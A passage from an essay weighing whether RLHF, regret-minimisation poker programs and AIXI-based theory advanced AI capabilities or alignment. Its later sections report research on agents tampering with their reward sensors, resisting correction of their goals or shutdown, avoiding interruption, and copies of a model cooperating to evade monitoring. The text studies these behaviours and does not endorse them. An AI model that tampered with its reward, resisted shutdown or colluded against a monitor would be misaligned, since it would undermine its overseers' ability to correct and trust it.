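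An early warning came when Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

None of this needed new mathematics of preference. Two groups had already trained agents on comparisons in 2012, on small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues said their main contribution was scale. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

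### InstructGPT

OpenAI applied the method to general-purpose language models in InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict internet text and often did that instead of following the user's instructions. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. First, they trained it to imitate demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. Then the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons, so this is an efficient way to collect them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a KL penalty.

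They tested the result on prompts from customers whose data they hadn't used in training. Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41), but it wasn't significantly less biased.

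Most of the gain from human feedback was in getting the model to do what people asked, so it was not equivalent to a hundredfold increase in size. The contractors were judging how well a response served the user, and GPT-3 could already do much of what they wanted if someone prompted it well. Training on human feedback made performance worse on several public benchmarks, though Ouyang and colleagues could greatly reduce the loss by mixing in some of the original kind of training. Getting a model to do what people ask is alignment, at least in the everyday sense, and it is also what customers pay for. Under the rule, helping alignment and helping capabilities are different effects, but here a single change to the model did both.

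### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Preference training has since become a standard stage in making a chatbot, and many developers have simplified it. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives r = β log(π / π₀) plus a term that is the same for every response to a given prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences in reward, so developers can fit the policy directly to the comparisons. Later methods drop more of the theory. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes one that assumes no reward model at all and another that needs only a judgement of whether each response is desirable.

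The larger change has been the growth of training on tasks whose results a program can check. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run code against tests, so neither task needs a model of human preference. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned much of its mathematical and programming skill this way. DeepSeek still used preference models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no simple check exists.

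This makes the theory of preference look less important to the recent gains in mathematics and programming than it was to the first chatbots. But training on checked answers keeps the reinforcement learning from RLHF and changes only the source of the reward. OpenAI's alignment researchers built a lot of infrastructure for training language models this way, so their work may have influenced the newer training even where it doesn't use their reward models.

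### Whether the work did more harm than good

Paul Christiano, who led much of this work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align AI is for people, perhaps with AI assistance, to evaluate a system's actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He expects this to fail in some cases, such as when people can't judge an action's consequences. But before 2017, most researchers he spoke to considered even the basic method impractical. He thought it was hard to study its deeper problems or build better methods on it until somebody had made it work.

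He also thought the harm was small, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early language model training, brought powerful AI a few days closer.

His main critic in the comments found this very confusing so soon after the launch of ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users within two months, according to an estimate Reuters reported. The critic attributed most of that success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with users and made it much easier to try, and that many people hadn't realised how good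 language models already were.

The two were closer on the size of the effect than this suggests. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated a delay nearer eight to sixteen weeks, expecting more of the new money to go directly towards AGI. Neither estimate rests on much data. But even sixteen weeks is less than a third of the one-year margin in Soares's toy model, and that estimate covers the effect of the whole release, not only the part due to RLHF.

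How much RLHF contributed depends on how good the alternatives were. InstructGPT provides some evidence against Christiano, since contractors preferred it about 73 per cent of the time to a model of the same size that had learned only from demonstrations. He was more impressed by a comparison of two later OpenAI models. The earlier one had learned by imitating responses that reviewers rated highly, and the later one had trained against a reward model. He had seen tests suggesting a real but modest difference, although other commenters pointed out that the models may also have had different pretraining data. The critic then cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in early 2023. Some people guessed that it had no RLHF, while others blamed poor training in general. The case is not good evidence, because no one outside Microsoft knows how the company trained the model.

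It is also uncertain whether other laboratories would have found the method. The critic said that, of those focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own version, and former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic. That isn't quite right, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites two DeepMind projects among the earlier uses of reward models, one for answering questions and one for a general assistant. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's larger effort on language models in 2018, worked on both after moving to DeepMind, so these weren't independent discoveries either.

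I doubt companies would have overlooked the method for long, since the formula was seventy years old and the basic approach had been in print since 2012. But a delay of a year or two seems possible, and a delay of that length matters for the rule.

Another commenter argued that the alignment researchers achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if not. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits. This is fair, but if the technique was coming regardless, the benefit to safety is also only that researchers had it earlier, and they needed to use the extra time well. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with models of GPT-3's size, so researchers might have lost little by waiting. His case also rests on weighing benefits against harms, much like the ratio test, which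 Soares rejects.

Nielsen (2025) objects more broadly, in *ASI existential risk*, that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, including the ability to create dangerous technologies more easily, whether or not the system itself gets out of control. On this view, much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and making a system obedient doesn't compensate for that. If he is right, RLHF's success as alignment is not much of a defence.

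### Reward over-optimization

Preference models have also let researchers study what happens when a system pursues an imperfect version of a goal. This is normally hard to measure because each check needs more human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and then optimized a policy against the smaller models.

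At first, the true reward rose along with the smaller model's score. Beyond a certain point, the score kept rising while the true reward fell, which is over-optimization. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. When Gao and colleagues generated n responses and kept the one with the highest score, the true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is not the penalty from before). The reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then tested its prediction at 60,000, so it was more than a curve drawn through existing points.

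Some of the findings bear directly on safety. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger policies did not over-optimize more than smaller ones, which is mildly reassuring. Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent over-optimization, but it worked only like stopping training early and gave no better true reward at a given KL distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

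They also considered a simple explanation, that the score is the true reward plus independent random error. If the reward and the error both have bell-shaped distributions, selecting for a high score still raises the true reward on average, though by less than the score suggests. A fall in the true reward must therefore have another cause, such as errors that become much larger on unusual responses.

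Dropping the separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward. Correcting for response length didn't fix the problem either, and may have made it worse.

The amount of data sets another limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a response's quality as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many draws is only so far above average. A policy with KL divergence K from the original can't move far from average either. Together these give

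gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p were 1, then 3,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 4.2 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow 5.2. A hundred times as much data buys one more standard deviation, provided the policy is free to move far enough to use it. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM): less wastes data, and more risks over-optimization. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted shape closely.

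These results are useful for safety because they give developers a rough idea of how hard they can optimize before training starts to do harm. They are just as useful to a company that only wants the best product from its labelling budget. They also treat the judgments of a gold model or an AI judge as the truth, so they don't show mistakes that human judges would make.

### What choices can't reveal about goals

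Suppose a contractor prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. She may value confidence, or she may value truth and have been fooled by the confident answer. Both explanations predict the same choice, and more comparisons of the same kind won't separate them. A reward model treats every choice as the result of a difference in scores plus random error, so it will learn to give confident answers higher scores.

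To infer what a person wants, one always has to assume something about how well she chooses, because someone who perfectly pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always picks the worst action for achieving it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to identify the person's goal, since some absurd combinations of goal and competence are about as simple as the sensible one. Bradley-Terry assumes that errors are random and less likely when the stakes are higher. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that if the person's irrationality or bias takes some other, unknown form, the inferred preferences may be poor.

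This result about agency does help alignment, at least by showing researchers which problem more data won't solve. It does little to help developers make a model more capable, so it fits the rule better than the Bradley-Terry formula does.

A related difficulty arises when people disagree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and they say they aligned InstructGPT to a specific group, mostly those contractors and the researchers themselves, rather than to human values in general. Suppose 73 per cent of people always prefer response A and the other 27 per cent always prefer B. The formula gives A a score one point higher, just as it would if everyone mildly preferred A. If the two responses were equally likely to begin with, a policy trained with β = 0.1 will then give A to nearly everyone, including the people who always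 prefer B.

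## Regret minimisation and superhuman poker

Preference models became useful only after researchers combined them with large neural networks. The study of regret, another part of decision theory, led almost directly to a capability. The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proposed a simple rule for repeated choices in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), and by 2017 a program built on a version of it had beaten professional poker players. Poker also shows how hard it is to separate agency from learning, because game theorists and learning theorists both teach the result behind the program as part of their own subject.

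### Regret and regret matching

A player's regret for an action is how much more she would have earned by taking it, if everyone else had acted the same. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses the example of rock-paper-scissors played for a dollar. Suppose she plays rock, her opponent plays paper, and she loses her dollar. Paper would have drawn, so her regret for paper is 0 − (−1) = 1. Scissors would have won, so her regret for scissors is 1 − (−1) = 2. Her regret for rock is 0, because she played it.

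Under regret matching, she adds up her regrets over all past rounds and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. She ignores negative totals, and if no total is positive she chooses at random. In the next round she plays paper with probability one third, scissors with probability two thirds and never rock. Suppose she plays scissors and loses to rock. This adds 1 to her regret for rock and 2 to her regret for paper, so the totals are now 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, and her next mix is one sixth rock, one half paper and one third scissors. She mixes her actions because an opponent could predict her if she always played the one she regretted most.

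Her regret over many rounds is the difference between what the best single fixed strategy would have earned and what she earned. Having no regret is a modest standard. If her opponent alternates between rock and paper, someone who could see the future would win a dollar every round. The best fixed strategy is always playing paper, which earns an average of 50 cents a round, so she has no regret if she averages 50 cents too.

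Regret matching meets this standard in the long run against any opponent, because of a cancellation. In the second round above, the opponent's rock made rock worth 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. Her mix of one third paper and two thirds scissors was therefore worth −1/3, and the expected new regrets were 1/3 for rock, 4/3 for paper and −2/3 for scissors. Multiply these by her old totals of 0, 1 and 2, and they add up to 0 + 4/3 − 4/3 = 0. The same happens whatever the opponent plays. As a result, the sum of the squared positive totals can grow by at most a fixed amount per round, and the totals themselves grow only like the square root of the number of rounds. For a game with A actions and a gap of D between the best and worst payoffs, this gives

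average regret after T rounds ≤ D√A / √T.

In rock-paper-scissors D is 2 and A is 3, so the limit is about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0035 after a million.

### From low regret to equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players then choose each action a third of the time. Two players who both have low regret will approach this equilibrium, so nobody has to calculate it in advance.

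Suppose Ann and Bob play a zero-sum game, where one player's winnings are the other's losses. Over many rounds Ann wins v per round on average, and both have average regret of at most ε. Since Ann's regret is low, no fixed strategy would have earned her more than v + ε per round against the mixes of moves Bob used. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against those mixes as it would against their average, so nobody can expect to win more than v + ε per round against Bob's average mix. By the same reasoning, Ann's average mix wins at least v − ε per round on average against anyone. If both play their average mixes, neither can gain more than 2ε per round by switching. After 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, 2ε is about 7 cents.

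Only the averages settle down, and Neller and Lanctot warn that the strategies in individual rounds remain highly erratic. The argument also requires a two-player zero-sum game, because v must be both Ann's gain and Bob's loss. For games in general, Hart and Mas-Colell proved a weaker result about a slightly different procedure, in which players compare other actions with the one they played last and often repeat it. Their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, where players may coordinate through a shared signal. For example, a couple who want to go out together but disagree about where could toss a coin, and neither would gain by ignoring the result.

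### Regret at every decision point

A poker strategy has to specify what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets, so there are far too many strategies to keep a regret total for each one. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues solved this in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) by keeping separate totals at each decision point. A decision point covers all the situations a player can't tell apart, such as those where she holds the same cards and has seen the same bets but her opponent's cards differ.

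Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) has a program play against itself. At each decision point, the program works out how much better each action would have done, assuming the player had tried to reach that point. It weights the result by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would have let her reach it, ignoring the probability of her own choices. Otherwise, a player who always folds a certain hand would never find out whether it was worth bluffing with later.

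Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the regret for the whole game is no greater than the sum of the positive regrets at the decision points. The program can therefore use regret matching at each point separately, and its average strategy will approach an equilibrium.

They tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which fixes the size of each bet. The full game has almost 10^18 states, so they grouped similar hands together to reduce this to about 1.65 trillion, roughly a hundred times as many as earlier methods could handle. After two billion rounds of self-play, which took less than 14 days on four processors, CFR's strategy would lose an average of at most 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand to any opponent in the simplified game, compared with 750 thousandths for a player who always folds.

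The theory supplied the algorithm but did not predict how well it would work. With tens of millions of decision points, the general bound after two billion rounds is still more than a thousand times the range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. Zinkevich and colleagues proved a tighter bound for poker, but only the experiment showed that the method was practical.

A later version, CFR+, resets negative regret totals to zero after every round. An action that did badly early on can then be played again as soon as it starts to do well, even if its gains haven't yet made up for its earlier losses. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to solve limit hold'em almost exactly.

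### Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any amount they have, and the two-player game has about 10^161 decision points. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes Libratus, a program that plays this game. Libratus first used a form of CFR to compute a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game with fewer bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together. Later in a hand, it re-solved the rest of the game in finer detail. Overnight, it added responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used but the blueprint lacked.

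Solving part of a poker hand is harder than looking ahead in chess. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm explain why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player moves first in secret. If she assumes her opponent will choose evenly among the three actions, every move looks equally good, and she may decide to always play rock, which her opponent can beat by switching to paper. A poker program has to allow for such adjustments and keep its own actions balanced across all the hands it might hold. Pluribus, the paper's six-player program, therefore lets each player choose among four ways of continuing beyond the point where its search stops.

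| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Two-player no-limit hold'em | Six-player no-limit hold'em |
| Opponents | Four professionals, each playing alone against it | Five professionals at a time, from a pool of 13 |
| Hands | 120,000 over 20 days in January 2017 | 10,000 over 12 days |
| Big blinds won per 1,000 hands | 147 | 48 |
| Computing for the blueprint | About 6 million core hours | 12,400 core hours |

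A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm built it. It used about 25 million core hours, and Brown and Sandholm's short paper *Libratus* (2017) attributes 13 million of these to experiments and evaluation. Two years later, the blueprint for Pluribus would have cost about $144 to compute at cloud prices.

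The evidence for Libratus is much stronger than the evidence for Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm put the chance of such a result by luck at 0.0002, treating the hands as independent. Pluribus led by 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 25 even after a technique that removes much of the luck from the score. That lead is just under two standard errors, and it counts as significant because the test was one-sided, checking only whether Pluribus was winning and not whether it differed from the professionals in either direction. A second experiment, in which two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, gives some support. Pluribus won 32 big blinds per 1,000 hands, with a standard error of 15.

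Libratus combined a blueprint strategy with search, and used regret minimisation for both (CFR+ for the search). The blueprint alone lost narrowly to the best earlier program, though well within the margin of error, while the full system beat that program by 63 big blinds per 1,000 hands. According to Brown and Sandholm, every competitive hold'em program of at least the previous six years had computed its strategy with some form of CFR. Regret minimisation therefore meets the first section's standard for a use in capabilities.

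Pluribus plays six-player poker, where the equilibrium theorem, its algorithm's main guarantee, doesn't apply. Even an exact equilibrium might not help there. Suppose several lemonade sellers choose places on a circular beach, each wanting to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each seller picks a different arrangement and takes a place in it, they probably won't be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat good players rather than to find an equilibrium.

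### How much it mattered outside poker

Superhuman poker would probably have arrived without CFR, though perhaps some years later. Other theorists had found procedures that lead to correlated equilibria in 1997 and 1999. When Zinkevich and colleagues were writing, Geoffrey Gordon had another way to minimise regret in large games, and rival methods had already solved simplified games with 10^10 states. But Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, still described CFR and its variants as the fastest approach in practice. The search used in Libratus looks less dependent on one group, since the makers of a rival program, DeepStack, independently developed something similar at about the same time.

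CFR remains a standard tool for games with hidden information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it and CFR+ as the way to handle such games, and *Student of Games* (2021) combined it with search and learning in one algorithm that plays both poker and games like chess. It also has commercial and military uses. Maderer and Young (2019) report in *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* that Sandholm founded one company to apply his laboratory's technology to business and medicine, and another for defence and intelligence.

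There is no public evidence that the leading language models of 2025 and 2026 depend on CFR, and it would be hard to apply to most of what they do. CFR requires known rules and payoffs, and a way to work out what would have happened after actions nobody took. These are easy to get in poker but not in a conversation or a large programming project. Brown later joined OpenAI and worked on o1, a 2024 model that does better when it reasons for longer before answering. If his experience with poker helped, the relevant lesson would be the value of search rather than a theorem about regret.

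By Soares's measure, the harm was probably small, because a better poker player does little to bring AGI closer. The benefit to alignment has also been small so far. Some alignment theories built on AIXI state their guarantees as regret bounds, but those guarantees are hopes for future systems. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code for Pluribus because of a more ordinary danger, since people play poker for money, but they published pseudocode for its main parts.

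### One theorem in two fields

Whether any of this counts against the rule depends on which theory CFR belongs to. Zinkevich and colleagues call regret "an online learning concept", where online learning is the study of decisions made in sequence with feedback between them. Neller and Lanctot call regret matching a game-theoretic algorithm. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) describes CFR as a learning algorithm. Nebel and Mattmüller teach it in their lectures on *Game Theory*. The original paper on regret matching, by Hart and Mas-Colell, carries two of the codes economists use to classify research, one for noncooperative games and one for search, learning and information.

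The two fields share mathematics as well as vocabulary. In 1956 David Blackwell studied a decision-maker who receives several payoffs at once and wants to steer their averages into a target region, whatever an opponent does. If each payoff is the regret for one action, and the target is the region where no regret is positive, his theorem implies that a player can learn to do as well as the best fixed action. If both players in a zero-sum game do this, they approach an equilibrium. Publishing the learning result therefore also reveals most of a method for finding equilibria.

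A defender of the rule could reply that we should sort theories by the question they answer. The theory of agency would then cover what an agent should choose, and the theory of learning how it can get better at choosing. The definition of a Nash equilibrium would belong to agency, since it doesn't specify how players might find one, and CFR would belong to learning. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, similarly argued for separating the aims of research on learning among several agents. Those aims include using learning to compute an equilibrium, describing how people and animals learn around others, and working out how an agent should learn.

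This helps to sort questions, but a single theorem can answer several of them. A programmer can use a regret bound to decide how long to run CFR, and a player can use the same bound to decide how to bet. Shoham and colleagues also list the aim of finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, so that no player would gain by learning differently. That question is about both what to choose and how to improve, because the players are choosing a way to improve. Pluribus is also hard to classify. It improved by playing against itself, without data from human games, and then used a strategy that didn't adapt to the people at the table. One could call the self-play learning, or just a long calculation of what to choose.

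The bigger problem is that the sorting protects the rule from counterexamples. An equilibrium theorem would count as agency theory until somebody found a practical way to compute the equilibrium, and the capability would then count against learning theory. This wouldn't help a researcher deciding whether to publish the theorem, who needs to know whether such a method is likely to follow.

Still, the overlap is only partial. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* (2007), a reply to Shoham and colleagues, Peter Stone argued that game theory is not a useful frame for all learning among several agents. Much of learning theory, such as the study of why neural networks generalize, involves no other player, and functional decision theory includes no procedure for improving with practice. Sorting by question works well enough for those topics but not for regret, which has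 done far more than functional decision theory to make AI systems capable.

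## AIXI and the alignment theories built on it

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is a definition of an ideal agent, but it consists mostly of a theory of learning. People have since drawn on it for both AI development and alignment research. One of Hutter's students co-founded DeepMind, and one of the more ambitious programmes in alignment theory tries to solve the problems in AIXI.

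### How AIXI chooses

An intelligent agent learns a model of the world from its observations, prefers simple models to complicated ones, and uses the model to plan. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) explains that AIXI formalizes these with older ideas, using Bayesian probability for the learning, Ray Solomonoff's prior for the preference for simplicity, and expected utility for the planning.

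A prior is a set of weights that a reasoner gives to hypotheses before seeing any evidence. To get Solomonoff's, imagine every program that a general-purpose computer could run, and treat each one as a hypothesis about the source of a sequence of 0s and 1s. A program L bits long gets the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1. Bayesian updating then removes the programs whose output disagrees with the data and leaves the rest in the same proportions. With only three hypotheses, and invented lengths, it works like this:

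| Hypothesis | Length | Relative weight at the start | After 010101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0s | 8 bits | 128 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 alternate forever | 10 bits | 32 | 32 |
| 0 and 1 alternate for six symbols, then only 1s | 15 bits | 1 | 1 |

The predictor now gives a probability of 32/33, or 97 per cent, to the next symbol being 0. If a 1 appears instead, only the last hypothesis still fits the data.

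This method learns very well when it includes every program. Suppose a program of K bits generates the sequence. Whenever the predictor gives the actual next symbol a probability below one half, programs with more than half of the remaining weight fail to predict it and drop out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^−K, the weight of the true program, so it can halve at most K times. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long the sequence is.

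Hutter turned the predictor into an agent. The hypotheses are now programs that take in the agent's actions and put out its observations and rewards. If h is everything that has happened so far, the value of acting well from now on is

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(e | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, e)].

The sum is over every observation e the agent might receive next, where r is the reward that comes with e and ξ(e | h, a) is the probability that the weighted programs give to e after action a. The V on the right is the value of acting well from the following step, and it is calculated the same way, step by step, until a final step called the horizon. AIXI takes the action with the greatest value. It will try something new if the information is worth more than the reward it gives up, because V includes what it could do with that information.

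No computer can run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly. Even with the probabilities, planning would take too much computation. Two actions and two possible observations at each step give about 1.1 trillion possible futures over 20 steps.

In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that the main obstacle for AIXI is that a single hypothesis can take unlimited time to run. The number of hypotheses is less of a problem, since known algorithms can learn efficiently in some settings with exponentially many possible worlds. She called AIXI perfect only in the sense that it is the most powerful agent imaginable, under some assumptions, and added that it is "very, very, very not safe"; somebody would still have to give it the right goal.

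### Legg, DeepMind and a Pac-Man player

Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg used the same mathematics to measure intelligence. Their 2007 measure adds up the reward a policy would earn in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. Kosoy points out that the scores depend heavily on the computer used to define simplicity. For Solomonoff's predictor, changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program's length, but no comparable theorem limits the effect on the intelligence measure.

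Legg finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. AIXI therefore had a documented influence on one of the company's founders, but its influence on the company's systems is much less clear. DeepMind became known in 2013 for a program that learned to play Atari games by combining a neural network with Q-learning, a method from 1989 for estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a kind of tree search already used in computer Go, and neither system needed Solomonoff's prior.

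AIXI may have convinced Legg that general intelligence was a well-defined engineering goal, and DeepMind might not exist without that conviction, but this is conjecture and hard to test. In a 2011 interview, Legg also ranked AI as his number one risk for this century.

The clearest use of AIXI in a working program is an approximation that Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of models, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. An algorithm from data compression can average over these models quickly, again favouring the simpler ones. The agent also samples possible futures instead of searching all of them. Without being given the rules of any game, it learned to play noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a form of Pac-Man in which it could sense only part of the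 maze. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The AIXI approximation by Veness and his co-authors meets the standard of a named system whose builders needed the result, but its effect on capabilities was small. Two years later, DeepMind's network was learning from the pixels of Atari games, which are far too rich for the approximation's models, which look for patterns in a few recent bits. David Silver, one of Veness's co-authors, went on to lead the work on AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's search method was older than the AIXI approximation.

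A bolder claim is that modern language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers, the networks behind these models, already learn with something like a practical version of Solomonoff's prior. Even if they do, engineers designed transformers mostly by trial and error, so the theory may explain their capability without having sped up its development.

### Embedded agents at Google

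More recent work gives a better reason to expect that the theory will be used to make AI more capable. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) rebuilt AIXI as an agent that is part of its world in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Most of them work at Google, including Hutter, who is now at Google DeepMind. They want AI agents with better social abilities, such as the ability to negotiate for people whose interests partly conflict.

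Standard reinforcement learning makes an agent do more of what worked in the past, but past success is a poor guide when the other agents are learning too. Developers of language models usually train a network to predict, then use the predictor only as a starting point for the policy. Meulemans and colleagues propose that the agent use its predictions to anticipate how the other agents will change.

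AIXI stands outside the world it predicts, like Alexei in *Embedded Agency*. Each of the new agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its choice can therefore be evidence of what similar agents will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma described earlier, where two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, let q be the agent's probability that its opponent will make the same choice. Cooperating is worth q × $1,000,000, and defecting is worth q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000. Cooperating is better if q is above 50.05 per cent, as it is against an exact copy, where q is 1. The threshold is the same in Newcomb's problem.

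The agent can reason this way without seeing its opponent's code because it favours simpler universes, and a universe in which two agents run similar programs takes fewer bits to describe than one in which their programs are unrelated.

To learn reliably, the agent needs the true universe to be among its hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents model each other. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob is simulating Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by using reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein and others developed in work on agent foundations. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and it answers at random where any definite reply would be wrong. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will output 0 or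 1, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. Either definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle can give each answer half the time.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth approach a state where each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs. An earlier solution used reflective oracles. Kosoy had objected that many different oracles exist and all the agents must use the same one, which in effect means that somebody designed the agents to be compatible. That assumption seems more plausible for copies of one company's model than for the products of rival companies.

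This is the most direct route so far from agent foundations to capabilities research at a large company. It weakens one of Soares's reasons for making an exception for the field, that people eager to build on its ideas were looking elsewhere. But the universal agents in the paper, like AIXI, are ideals, and there is no public evidence that a Google product uses them. Agents that cooperate with similar agents would also bring both benefits and risks for safety. For example, a developer who uses one copy of a model to monitor another wouldn't want the two to cooperate in evading the check.

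### Reward tampering and shutdown

Because AIXI has an exact definition, researchers can prove how a very capable agent would misbehave. It might, for example, interfere with its own reward. Suppose an honest task gives a reward of 0.8 per step for 100 steps, but the agent could instead use the first 10 steps, unrewarded, to rewire its sensor to show a reward of 1 for the remaining 90. AIXI would tamper with the sensor because that gives a total reward of 90 rather than 80. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered an imaginary "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations, and concluded that an agent maximising reward would use it.

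An agent that values the finished work itself avoids this failure. It gives no credit to false sensor readings, so the honest plan scores 80 and the dishonest one scores 0. In 2016 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that an ideal agent has no reason to change its utility function if it judges the future by its current one and foresees the effects of the change. This protects well against tampering, but such an agent would also have a reason to stop its designers from correcting a mistake in its goals.

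In a 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, considered reward signals that might be corrupted in some situations. Without further assumptions, no agent can learn to do well, because it can't tell a good situation from one where the reward signal is falsely high. It can do better if it gets information about one situation while it is in another, because it can then compare information from different situations.

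Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) modelled an agent's shutdown, or death, as a reward of zero for ever. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, staying alive never brings less reward than dying, so AIXI tries to survive. If a programmer subtracts 1 from every ordinary reward, staying alive brings rewards between −1 and 0, and AIXI prefers to die. The same subtraction wouldn't affect any decision if the agent always lived for the same number of steps.

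Also in 2016, Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that people sometimes interrupt. A robot might learn to stay indoors because going outdoors leads to interruptions and lost reward. They showed that Q-learning avoids this bias in the long run, because it estimates what the best actions would earn rather than what the robot earned after people overrode it. They also described an ideal learner, similar to AIXI, with the same property. In the long run, such agents act as though nobody will interrupt them again, so they don't learn to avoid interruptions, though this gives them no reason to favor correction.

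These theorems gave alignment researchers precise versions of problems they had discussed informally. But as far as anyone has reported, no developer relies on them to stop a deployed model from tampering with its reward. They would hardly help someone who only wanted a stronger AI, so this part of the work fits the agency half of the rule fairly well.

### What Kosoy thinks AIXI lacks

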